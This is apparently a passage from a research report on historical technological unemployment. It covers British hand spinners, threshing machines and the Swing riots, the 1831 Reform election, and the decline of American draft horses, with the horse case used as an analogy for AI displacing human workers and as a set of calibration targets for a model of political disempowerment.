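*A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, Schneider's summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. The historian Craig Muldrew had earlier suggested perhaps 10 percent for England. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) instead used the supply of fiber to estimate that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750. Most spinners worked part time, so any headcount depends on an assumption about hours. Women fitted spinning around farm work, and in some months it was the only paid work they could get.

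Cotton was the easiest fiber to spin by machine and was mechanized first, followed by wool and flax. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. By the 1851 census, less than 1 percent of the population held textile factory jobs created by the new machines, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 percent of the population would have needed new kinds of work. This figure compares shares of the population eighty years apart, and the population more than doubled in that time, so it isn't a count of women who lost their jobs.

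The new jobs were also poorly located. Early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote valleys, and offered little work for husbands. Factory wages in the 1790s were about twice the long-run average for hand spinning, but Humphries and Schneider report that employers still struggled to recruit. Many turned to orphans supplied by the parishes.

### Turning written reports into numbers

Britain had no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources to record, place by place, whether women could find work, what kind of work it was, and whether the writer blamed machines for any loss of work. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), used more than 2,200 such observations. The study relies mostly on the agricultural writer Arthur Young's travel surveys from around 1770, Frederick Eden's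 1797 survey of the poor, and parishes' answers to a royal commission on poor relief in 1834.

Around 1770, work for women was widely available, and Young found spinning in more than half the places he described. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered in 1834, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 14 percent reported none, and 19 percent said the work was seasonal. The seasonal group partly overlaps with the others. Several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

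This contrast could arise because the two sources cover a different mix of places, so Schneider also compared parishes that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey. In the first period, all of these parishes had work for women, though in one it was scarce or irregular, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, half reported only little or irregular work, and more than 20 percent reported seasonal work. This matched comparison is the best evidence in the study, but it sets the account of a traveler interested in farming against those of parish officials who had to pay for poor relief and may have been inclined to stress the shortage of work.

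These sources provide two endpoints and no annual series. Eden's survey falls between them but covers fewer places than Young's. More than twenty years after the machines began to spread, Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Perhaps wool spinning had not yet declined, or many cotton spinners had found other work. A steady decline from 1770 and a collapse after 1800 would both fit this evidence, so a modeler can't calculate a half-life.

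Pay probably fell before the work disappeared, as it did for the weavers. According to Burnette, wages for hand spinning fell as the machines spread. *The Industrial Revolution* cites a 1793 report from Huntingdonshire that spinning still offered women constant but poor employment, and that they preferred to work outdoors. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, machines drove out the less skilled spinners first, and the others had to spin finer thread, doing more work for the same money.

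The 64-year gap creates a second problem. A woman who was spinning at twenty in 1770 would have been 84 in 1834, so the later survey mostly describes the daughters and granddaughters of the original spinners. It measures what happened to entrants, and incumbents may have fared better or worse. Other trades show that the difference can be large. In English bootmaking between 1851 and 1911, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and 144,000 new ones appeared, but established bootmakers rarely lost their places because the old trade shrank as young men stopped entering it. That study uses individual census records, which don't exist for the spinners.

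### Whether the women found other work

Schneider acknowledges that many scholars doubt machines have ever put large numbers of people out of work for long. The Nobel-winning economic historian Joel Mokyr is one of them. On their view, the spinners must have moved into other work or stopped looking for it.

Burnette notes that lace-making and straw-plaiting replaced spinning in a few places, but women elsewhere remained unemployed. Verdon's thesis on women's work in three counties found that their opportunities to work and earn stayed much the same, and perhaps even grew, between about 1790 and 1840. Among older accounts, Ivy Pinchbeck thought that women's day labor on farms increased during the wars with France and fell in the depression afterward, while K. D. M. Snell thought that it shrank from the late eighteenth century onward. Verdon concluded that Snell was right about the corn-growing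 region he studied, according to a review in History in Focus.

This regional pattern makes the 1834 figures harder to interpret, because the survey can't separate two possible causes of the shortage. Farms in the corn counties may have been hiring fewer women for reasons unrelated to spinning. If so, spinning machines did not cause all of the shortage, though the loss of spinning would still have made it worse, since women used to spin when farms had no work for them.

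The other possibility is that women withdrew by choice, but this is unlikely to explain most of the loss. In the standard account of the "male breadwinner" family, husbands' wages rose in the nineteenth century and wives could afford to give up paid work. Humphries and Schneider (2021), in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work*, object that hand spinning vanished before men's earnings had risen much. Families came to depend on one wage before it could support them, and many ended up on poor relief. Real wages across the economy were probably flat until the 1830s. *The Industrial Revolution* does report that in some places better pay for weaving left women and children unwilling to compete with the jenny, an early spinning machine. But those households had gained from cheap yarn, and most spinners lived in households with no weaver.

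### What a spinner earned

Allen explains the spinning jenny much as he does the power loom, as a response to expensive labor. He assumes that in the mid-eighteenth century a hardworking spinner could make a pound of yarn in a full day and earn 8d for it. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, assembled thousands of records of earnings and output and found no such high wages. In their account, spinning paid poorly, employers had the power to keep wages low, and wages rose little before the machines arrived. They suggest that employers also wanted closer control over the pace and quality of the work.

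Allen (2018) replied in *Spinning their Wheels* that the records don't show how long anyone worked. Recorded earnings in the 1750s range from 0.2d to 16d a day, which surely reflects differences in hours as well as in pay. Many of the output figures come from charities and spinning schools, whose workers were there because they were poor or still learning. These workers produced 1 to 3 pounds a week, while spinners for the one commercial business in the sample averaged more than 10, though their yarn was low-grade.

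These criticisms are fair, but Allen's own estimate also has a weakness. He takes a figure of 9d for spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 from a history of the cotton trade published in 1823, and divides it by the 8.3d a day that women earned as servants. The answer, slightly more than one day's work per pound, assumes that a day's spinning paid as well as a day in service, which is close to the point in dispute. He therefore checks the result against an American government study of how long hand production took.

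The two sides are much closer on a typical spinner's annual earnings. Allen assumes she worked 120 days a year, or 40 percent of full time. At 8d a day she would earn £4 a year, which is close to Humphries and Schneider's averages after 1730. Allen also accepts that spinners earned little, and calls them the first example of mass technological unemployment. A modeler can therefore use the lost income without settling the argument about invention.

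The argument does matter for the feedback from pay to adoption, which the weavers' case suggested a model should include. If Humphries and Schneider are right, low pay did little to protect the spinners from mechanization. The later machines raised productivity a hundredfold, so they would probably have paid for themselves at almost any wage. Pay could at most have determined when and where the first jennies were worth building.

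The spinners and their families did protest, and they destroyed some machines in the 1770s. A booklet of 1780 proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire that year but did nothing. Humphries and Schneider suggest that the government tolerated the women's unemployment partly because male weavers were gaining from it. A model that treats workers as a single group leaves out the possibility that some gain while others lose.

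### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Laborers did it by hand through the winter, beating the crop with a flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a workable threshing machine in 1786. It spread slowly until about 1810, then faster as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Women and boys could do much of the remaining work. Households that had already lost the wife's winter spinning work could now also lose the husband's threshing work.

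The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents by 1832. Rioters burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and food, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", the name of an invented avenger. The army eventually put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

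Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France also contributed to the unrest, so machine breaking alone can't show how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the machines' effect across 9,674 parishes. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers, and added the machines mentioned in official surveys of farming. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6 percent in parishes with none.

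Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of their effect on unrest, or machines may have gone to places that were restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where machines were adopted. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes on heavy clay should then have had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to the mood of their laborers. These parishes had about as much unrest as the others before 1830, and similar shares of farm workers and of land under cereals, which supports the method.

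Moving from a parish with no heavy soil to one with nothing else lowers the number of recorded machines by 0.034 and the number of riots by 0.218. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

$$\frac{0.218}{0.034} \approx 6.4 \text{ riots per recorded machine.}$$

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is far above the 0.35 to 0.39 that an ordinary regression gives, and a modeler should not use it directly. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.308 riots. At 6.4 riots each, the machines would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than actually took place. The margin of error on that figure ranges from about two-thirds of the actual number of riots to nearly twice that number.

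Most of the machines are also missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those (11 percent) had a published advertisement mentioning one. If that share is typical, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine is closer to 0.7 riots. The evidence that machines caused riots is strong, but the estimated number of riots per machine could be off several-fold.

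The effect on unemployment is even less clear. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 7.6 percent where machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. These figures are probably differences between winter and summer rates, since the average winter rate in the same data is 12.8 percent and both groups could hardly fall below it. If so, the machines added about two percentage points to the winter peak.

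Threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots where laborers had other options. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Both results are only correlations, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample. In India, by contrast, Hai found that former weaving towns with better opportunities protested more. The two cases differ in timing, since English laborers rioted while they were losing their winter pay and the Indian boycott came decades after the cotton boom. Laborers near an English town could also leave their village altogether. A model should allow better outside options to either raise or lower mobilization, because the historical evidence doesn't settle which they do.

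An earlier discussion paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had riots. If so, the rioters won some protection by force. The published article leaves this result out, so the result is a weak basis for a target.

### Riots and the election of 1831

At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in 1830, and farm laborers were not among them. The large industrial cities outside London, except Liverpool, had no members of Parliament, while many small market towns had two. The Whig party's leaders wanted a limited reform of this system, and the Tory leaders opposed any reform. The Whigs took office in November 1830, and in March 1831 their reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. This margin was too narrow to overcome the House of Lords. The prime minister, Earl Grey, therefore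 asked the king for a new election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

The riots peaked between this election and the previous one, and some constituencies saw many more than others. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used this variation to test whether the Whigs and their Radical allies did better in 1831 where there had been more riots. They counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They also accounted for how each constituency had voted in 1826 and how its members had voted in February 1830 on giving seats to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester.

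Across all constituencies, reformers' average share of seats rose 13.7 percentage points, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. Aidt and Franck estimated the riots' contribution in three ways.

| Method | Estimated effect | Implied rise in the average reform share |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | 0.47 points per nearby riot | about 4.5 points |
| Matching similar constituencies | about 14 points where there was more than one riot | about 11 points |
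| Travel time from the first riots | 2.5 points per nearby riot | about 24 points |

In the last column, the first and third rows are the effect per riot multiplied by 9.5, the average number of riots per constituency. The third method uses a constituency's distance from Sevenoaks in Kent to predict how many riots it had, because the riots spread from there along the roads. Like the soil estimate, it implies more change than occurred. The regression's 4.5 points are a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck write that it explains about half. They get a higher figure by using 5.2 points, the gap between constituencies with many riots and those with almost none, but even that is less than two-fifths of the rise.

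The direction of the effect is better established than its size. If the riots had happened in places that leaned toward the Whigs anyway, nearby riots would also predict the results of the 1826, 1830 and 1835 elections, but they predict none of them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away made no detectable difference in 1831. Aidt and Franck's explanation is that voters who saw the violence firsthand feared a revolution and hoped that limited reform would prevent one.

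They also conclude that the reformers would not have won their majority without the riots, but this depends on the larger estimates. With the smallest, reformers would still have taken about 52 percent of English seats without the riots, though a thinner majority might not have been enough to get the bill past the Lords. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, a later study of the Commons vote of March 1831, Aidt and Franck found that violence in towns had some influence on members but violence in the countryside did not, while peaceful agitation played an important role. Both results can be true, since the later study concerns sitting members and the earlier one concerns voters a few weeks after that vote. Still, rural riots were one influence among several, and the Whig leaders had favored reform long before the riots began.

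### Votes for other people

After the election the Lords rejected the bill, and it became law in June 1832 only after further unrest in the towns and a promise from the king to create new lords if necessary. The Reform Act moved seats from decayed boroughs to the industrial cities and the counties. It gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year in the boroughs, and to tenants paying at least £50 a year in the counties. The electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Neither farm laborers nor women, who had done nearly all the spinning, gained the vote. Most male farm laborers could not vote until 1884.

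A useful target for a disempowerment model combines three results: displaced workers without the vote rioted, the riots helped to change who governed the country, and that change gave political rights to shopkeepers and prosperous tenant farmers, some of whom had been the rioters' targets. To reproduce this combination, a model needs at least three groups: the displaced, those already in power, and a middle group that those in power can win over with concessions. A model with a single variable for the political voice of "the people" will show 1832 as a gain, even though the laborers still had no voting power. A suitable numerical target is a shift of roughly 4 to 14 points in the reform share of seats, with no change in the laborers' right to vote. The upper end is the whole observed swing, and the range is wide because the methods give different estimates.

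The reformed Parliament's next major measure for the rural poor made many of them worse off. The royal commission whose survey Schneider used had also asked about the causes of the riots, and it attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment. But the Poor Law of 1834, which grew out of the commission's work, aimed to reduce dependence on relief, chiefly by offering able-bodied people help only inside a workhouse. Humphries and Schneider describe halfhearted efforts to move families to the factory districts, while the law mainly sought to encourage later marriage, fewer children and disciplined male breadwinners. The wider franchise probably didn't cause the law, since Whigs and Tories had both wanted to change poor relief before 1832. Still, the law shows that the laborers gained little protection from the new Parliament by helping to bring about parliamentary reform.

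## Draft horses in the United States, 1910–1960

American farms kept 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 to pull plows, mowers and wagons. As engines took over this work, the number fell to fewer than 3 million by 1960. This is the simplest of the historical episodes to model, because horses don't act politically.

The records are also good, because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated the number of farm animals every year. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) combines the USDA figures with prices, breeding rates and estimates of pulling power. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives headcounts and describes how little work the last animals did. In the table, the headcounts up to 1958 come from Csorba, while the 1960 headcount and all the power estimates, in millions of horsepower, come from Olmstead and Rhode.

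| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Animal power | Tractor power | Tractors' share of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | – | – | – |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

### Fast in the cities, slow on the farms

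The total number of farm horses and mules peaked in 1918. Work animals, meaning those aged three and over, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, once the last large generations of colts had grown up. Horses off the farm, which mostly hauled goods and people in towns, had started to decline much earlier. There were 3.45 million of them in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and only 0.38 million in 1925. The half-lives on farms (1918–60) and off them (1920–25) are

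$$\frac{42 \times \ln 2}{\ln(26.7/3)} \approx 13 \text{ years} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5 \times \ln 2}{\ln(2.13/0.38)} \approx 2 \text{ years.}$$

No single rate of replacement fits both farm and off-farm animals. At the farm rate, 1.6 million horses would still have been working off the farm in 1925, about four times the real number. At the off-farm rate, farms would have had only 3 million animals by about 1924, when they still had more than 20 million. A single rate fitted to the national total would miss the collapse in the towns, because farm animals made up more than 90 percent of that total.

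City and farm horses were much the same animals but did different tasks. By the early 1920s, a truck could do most of a city horse's work, while no tractor could yet weed between rows of growing corn. In a model, the rate of replacement therefore has to depend on the task as well as the worker.

City horses could also move to farms. In 1931 the USDA estimated that maintaining the farm stock took about 1.3 million colts a year, or 7 percent of the stock. If city horses had died at a similar rate and nobody had replaced them, their number would have fallen about 30 percent in five years, but it fell 82 percent. Owners must have sold or slaughtered most of the other horses, and some of those sold probably went to farmers. The two-year half-life therefore partly reflects horses changing jobs, which is closer to a displaced worker finding another occupation.

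The two-year figure is also uncertain because it rests on two estimates that Olmstead and Rhode take from a single USDA official. The land used to grow feed for off-farm animals gives a second estimate: it shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930, a half-life of about five years. A fair range for the off-farm half-life is two to five years, still far shorter than the half-life on farms.

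The farm decline was also uneven, speeding up over time. Based on Csorba's headcounts, the half-life of the farm horse population was about 24 years between 1920 and 1940, 11 years in the 1940s and under 7 years between 1950 and 1958. Handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, fell fastest at the start.

### How the price of a horse shrank the herd

The price of horses fell first. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a mature horse in 1925 was less than half its 1915 level. A horse works for many years, so the supply can't shrink quickly when demand drops, and the price has to fall until buyers will take the existing animals.

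Tractors made horses cheaper to buy and to feed, which helped horses compete with them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an economist's essay on the analogy between horses and workers, reports that the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In 1915, horses and mules ate the output of 93 million acres of cropland. As their numbers fell, farmers used that land for other crops, and tractors raised output further, which put downward pressure on crop prices.

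Most studies of farm costs found little difference between horses and tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was a stage in the adjustment, when falling horse prices kept the costs close, and not evidence that the tractor had little advantage. The handloom weavers' low pay probably slowed the power loom in the same way, but for horses the prices are on record.

Horse prices also fell in places that had hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices had already halved since 1920. Tractor dealers in California shipped horses they had taken as trade-ins to the South to keep them off the local market. Cheap animals helped to delay the South's switch to tractors. Between 1920 and 1940, animal power fell by about 10 percent in those four states and by 51 percent on the Pacific coast. A modeler who uses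 regions without tractors as an unaffected comparison group will underestimate the effect of tractors on horse prices.

Breeders then cut back, basing their decision on the price of a mature horse relative to the cost of raising one. Olmstead and Rhode call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of making a new one. When the ratio is below 1, buying an existing horse is cheaper than rearing a colt. They estimated rearing costs from a 1912 USDA survey and updated them with the prices of inputs such as grain, hay and labor. They compared changes in the ratio with changes in the number of colts per head of stock from 1914 to 1960. A lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio cut colts per head of stock by 6.8 to 9.2 percent, depending on the cost estimate. About 30 percent of the response came in the same year, and the rest came over the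 next three.

People also left the breeding trade quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys used to breed mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s, it was typically less than a third of its level a decade earlier.

With fewer colts, the average age of the stock rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935, and then the stock shrank. In 1931 the USDA noted that breeders were producing only about half the 1.3 million colts needed each year. A stock of 19 million was therefore losing about 650,000 animals a year, or 3.4 percent, which gives a half-life of 20 years, close to the 24 years observed between 1920 and 1940. If breeding had stopped completely, the half-life would still have been about 10 years.

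In the 1950s the stock fell faster than that, because old animals die at a higher rate and owners had also begun to send many more to slaughter. Federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 horses and mules for animal food in 1940 and more than 357,000 in 1952. According to Csorba, slaughter accounted for 6 percent of the animals that "disappeared" from farms in 1940 and 49 percent in 1956. But he counts only the net fall from one year to the next as disappearance, so slaughter's share of all deaths was smaller.

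For roughly the first two decades, the adjustment came mainly from owners breeding fewer colts, while most existing horses lived out their lives on the farm. An observer who judged displacement by how owners treated existing horses would have noticed little before the 1940s.

### Why farms kept both for so long

Early gasoline tractors were huge and could do little besides plow and drive equipment by belt. The Bull of 1913 was the first small, agile model, and Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first to be mass-produced. In January 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 mattered more in replacing horses because it could cultivate among growing crops. It was also among the first to have a power take-off, a shaft that drives towed machinery.

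Smaller changes also made tractors much more useful. Better air filters kept engines from wearing out within a year. One maker introduced rubber tires on its new models in 1932. The tires let tractors haul loads and in some uses raised their pulling efficiency by up to 50 percent. By 1938, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. General-purpose tractors rose from 38 percent of sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed a horse for any job.

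In 1940, four out of five farmers who owned tractors still kept horses or mules. That year, 53 percent of farms had draft animals and no tractor, 19 percent had both, and fewer than 5 percent had only a tractor. By 1954, 38 percent had only a tractor, though 20 percent still had both. Many farmers kept old animals they were fond of, but Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the joint ownership to jobs that tractors could not yet do.

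Headcounts lag well behind the loss of work. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power capacity farmers acquired each year, except in the worst of the Depression, although they still supplied most of the existing power. Late in the episode, many of the animals counted hardly worked. In 1956, about 15 percent of farm horses and mules did no farm work apart from riding. Among farms that worked their animals, two-thirds used them on fewer than 10 days that year.

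Neither tractor design nor tractor adoption progressed smoothly. The First World War sped up adoption. During the Depression, tractor sales slowed, real tractor prices rose, and horse breeding recovered slightly. A smooth curve from 1918 to 1960 leaves out these changes.

### Leontief's analogy and Jones's chart

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous. In a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, reprinted by Fabius Maximus (2015), he argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. People's role as the most important factor of production would then shrink, as the horse's had in farming. Displaced horses had not found other work, and he saw no guarantee that displaced workers would. Accepting lower wages would only delay their replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed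 the tractor, because machines can keep improving while wages and rations can't fall below what keeps the worker or the horse alive.

Edwards (2026) notes in *'Humans could go the way of horses'* that the popular phrase in the title shortens what Leontief wrote. Edwards also reports a much milder forecast from two Goldman Sachs analysts, who expect AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the whole adoption period.

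Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic revived the comparison in a short essay called *Horses* in December 2025. Jones argues that engines improved steadily for a very long time without displacing horses, and that horses then disappeared quickly once engines matched them. Jones writes that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, and hopes people will get "the two decades that horses did".

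The figure of 90 percent is too high. Farm animal power fell 53 percent in those twenty years, and the number of farm horses and mules fell 59 percent. The headcount probably fell more because the 1930 count included more colts too young to work. Jones's chart shows horses per person, which makes the fall steeper because the US population grew by about 23 percent over the same period, but the number of farm horses and mules per person still fell only 67 percent. Too few horses were left off the farm by 1925 to explain the difference.

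Jones is about right on the eventual scale of the decline, but it took thirty or forty years, not twenty. The farm stock per person fell by about 89 percent between 1930 and 1960, and by about 93 percent between 1920 and 1960. A model calibrated to a 90 percent loss in twenty years would have a half-life of 6 years, while the per-person figures for 1930 to 1950 imply one of 12 to 13 years.

The tractor took over the horse's work one task at a time, from plowing before 1920 to hauling in the 1930s. Jones's account fits the towns much better, because most of the horses there disappeared within about a decade.

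### Whether comparative advantage protects workers

Many economists reject the analogy, often citing comparative advantage. A worker who is worse than a machine at everything will still be less bad at some tasks than at others, and it can be worthwhile to give the worker those tasks and free the machine for the rest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who argued in 2015 that this principle strongly suggests most workers will still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy.

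The essay uses invented numbers to explain why the principle did not save the horse. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. A farmer with three acres to plow should have the horse plow one of them, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles.

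Comparative advantage determines which job a horse should do, but not whether that job covers the horse's upkeep. Suppose a horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day and costs 40 cents a day to keep. If hauling earns 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds 50 cents a day, and the farmer will keep it. If more trucks and tractors drive the rate down to 3 cents, the horse adds only 30 cents. Its comparative advantage hasn't changed, but the farmer now loses 10 cents a day by keeping it.

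The horse's earnings fell below the cost of its upkeep even though feed became cheaper, probably because other costs did not fall as much. Horses need shelter, veterinary care and a good deal of attention, even when they work little. USDA figures in Olmstead and Rhode put the care of farm horses at 792 million hours of work in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal.

For people, the essay's author sketches a small model in the comments below it. An economy makes one good in two ways, either with people who use equipment or with machines alone. Call the productivity of the human method $A_h$ and that of the automated method $A_r$, and let $\alpha$ be labor's share of the income from the human method. Investors put equipment wherever it earns most, so as automation improves they provide less of it per worker. The wage is then proportional to

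$$A_h\left(\frac{A_h}{A_r}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The wage holds steady only if $A_h$ grows at least $1-\alpha$ times as fast as $A_r$. If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, the usual value, and automated production improves by 10 percent a year, the human method has to improve by at least 3.3 percent a year. If it improves by only 1 or 2 percent, wages eventually fall below subsistence. The author guesses that the equivalent of $A_h$ for horses was roughly fixed between 1910 and 1960.

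Tabarrok (2025) thinks people will fare better with AI than horses did with engines, and *What About The Horses?* gives three reasons. First, engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they were better by about the same factor at every task, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. Second, people can use new technology to become more productive, whereas horses couldn't operate tractors. Third, people own the machines and will spend part of the gains on things other people make.

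The history of the tractor undercuts the first reason. For decades tractors were poor substitutes for horses in many jobs, so most tractor owners kept both. This only delayed the horse's displacement, because engineers kept working on the remaining jobs. Tabarrok's second reason is stronger. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) make a related point in *The Race between Man and Machine*, replying to Leontief that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks.

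Even horses gained new work from technology for a long time, though. Railways eliminated long-distance coaches, and between Liverpool and Manchester the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one in about three years. But rail passengers and freight still needed transport to and from stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, horse and mule numbers grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, according to a passage by Brynjolfsson and McAfee reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Handloom weavers had a similar boom when machines made yarn cheap. A long record of technology creating new work is therefore weak evidence that it will keep doing so once machines can do the new work too.

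In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) defines the horse outcome very strictly, as one in which no spending pays for any human labor at any stage of production. Albrecht supposes that AI fully automates 85 percent of the economy and that labor accounts for at least 30 percent of the cost of everything else. Labor would still receive at least 4.5 percent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30), so the horse outcome would not have occurred.

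By that standard it didn't happen to horses either, since millions were still on farms in 1960. If labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent to 4.5 percent, it would shrink by more than 92 percent, slightly more than the number of farm horses did. Albrecht rightly adds that a small share of a much larger economy could still be a lot of money. But Kulveit and co-authors' argument concerns how much governments and firms need people, and a 4.5 percent share is not reassuring about that.

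### People own things, vote and choose to have children

Another reply to the analogy is that horses owned nothing, so the gains from tractors went entirely to others. A person whose wage falls may still live on rent, dividends or a pension. Such income protects people in proportion to what they own, so it does little for anyone whose only asset is the ability to work. A disempowerment model should therefore track income from property separately from wages.

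In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief wrote that people differ from horses because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. In the 1983 chapter, he joked that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the defense budget. He wanted governments to respond to technological unemployment with shorter working hours and income support.

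People can vote and horses could not. This is the most important difference between the two cases, but it doesn't settle whether people are safe. Under the disempowerment hypothesis, votes may lose much of their force once governments no longer depend on people's work. The model is meant to test whether this happens, so treating the vote as protection assumes the answer. The horse series contains no information on this question.

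Horses differ most clearly from people in what determines their population. Owners decided how many horses existed. In 1920 American farms had over 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions, and breeders cut production within a few years of a fall in prices. Parents don't decide whether to have a child by comparing the market price of an adult worker with the cost of raising one, so the fall in horse numbers can't be used to forecast human numbers. At most it resembles the shrinking of an occupation as recruitment stops, and even that comparison may not hold, since young people kept taking up handloom weaving long after the pay had collapsed.

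A paper presented at the Hoover Institution compares the domestication of horses with a future under superintelligent AI. It argues that neither trade nor competition between AI systems would be likely to protect people, though it concedes that the analogy has limits. The figures on tractors can't test this argument about power, because people already controlled the horses before the tractor arrived.

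### Using the series as a target

The farm headcounts are the best target because they form a real series and different compilations agree well. Adding Olmstead and Rhode's off-farm estimate to Csorba's farm count gives about 28 million horses and mules in 1920, while Albrecht gives 27.3 million. These figures probably share official sources, so a cautious observation error might be 5 percent, about twice the gap between the two totals.

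Even a loose test then rules something out. Take a model in which farm horses decline at one constant rate from 1920 to 1958. It would put the 1940 stock at 8.8 million, when the count was 14.5 million. With an observation error of 5 percent and a model error of 10 percent, the implausibility is

$$\frac{14.5-8.8}{\sqrt{0.7^2+1.4^2}} \approx 3.6,$$

which is above the usual cutoff of 3. To survive, a model has to produce a decline that speeds up, through better tractors, an aging stock or both.

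A second usable target is the breeding response, a drop of 6.8 to 9.2 percent for each lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio of price to rearing cost. It applies to models in which an owner or employer decides how many entrants to create and bears the loss on each one. A third target is the order of events. The real price of horses had halved by 1925, new investment had shifted to tractors at about the same time, and the number of draft animals on farms did not fall to half its peak until 1943. The farm slump of the 1920s also pushed horse prices down, so engines do not explain the whole price fall.

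The off-farm numbers are too sparse to give more than a broad range of two to five years. The price of a horse is also unsuitable as a stand-in for a wage, because a buyer pays for all the animal's future work, minus its upkeep. The price can therefore fall when people expect tractors to improve, well before the animal loses any work.

The series should not run past 1960, because by then horses were increasingly kept for recreation. In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, DeLong (2026) quotes Annie Lowrey's count of 700,000 farm equines "on the payroll" in 2015. But a USDA survey had found 5.3 million equines in 1999, with more of them on farms than in 1960, and almost all were kept for recreation. The horse series includes no measure of political voice, but the tractor also displaced farm workers and their employers, many of whom could vote.

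## The American farm workforce since 1900: farm owners and sharecroppers

Agriculture employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Tractors and harvesting machines took over much of the work on both Mississippi cotton plantations and Iowa family farms, but the people who had done it differed greatly in political power. Most farm owners could vote, and many lived in areas with more legislative seats than their population justified. Most Black sharecroppers in the South, who worked a landlord's land for part of the crop, could not vote. Both groups went through the same mechanization, so comparing them gives some idea of how much political power at the outset affected what happened to workers.

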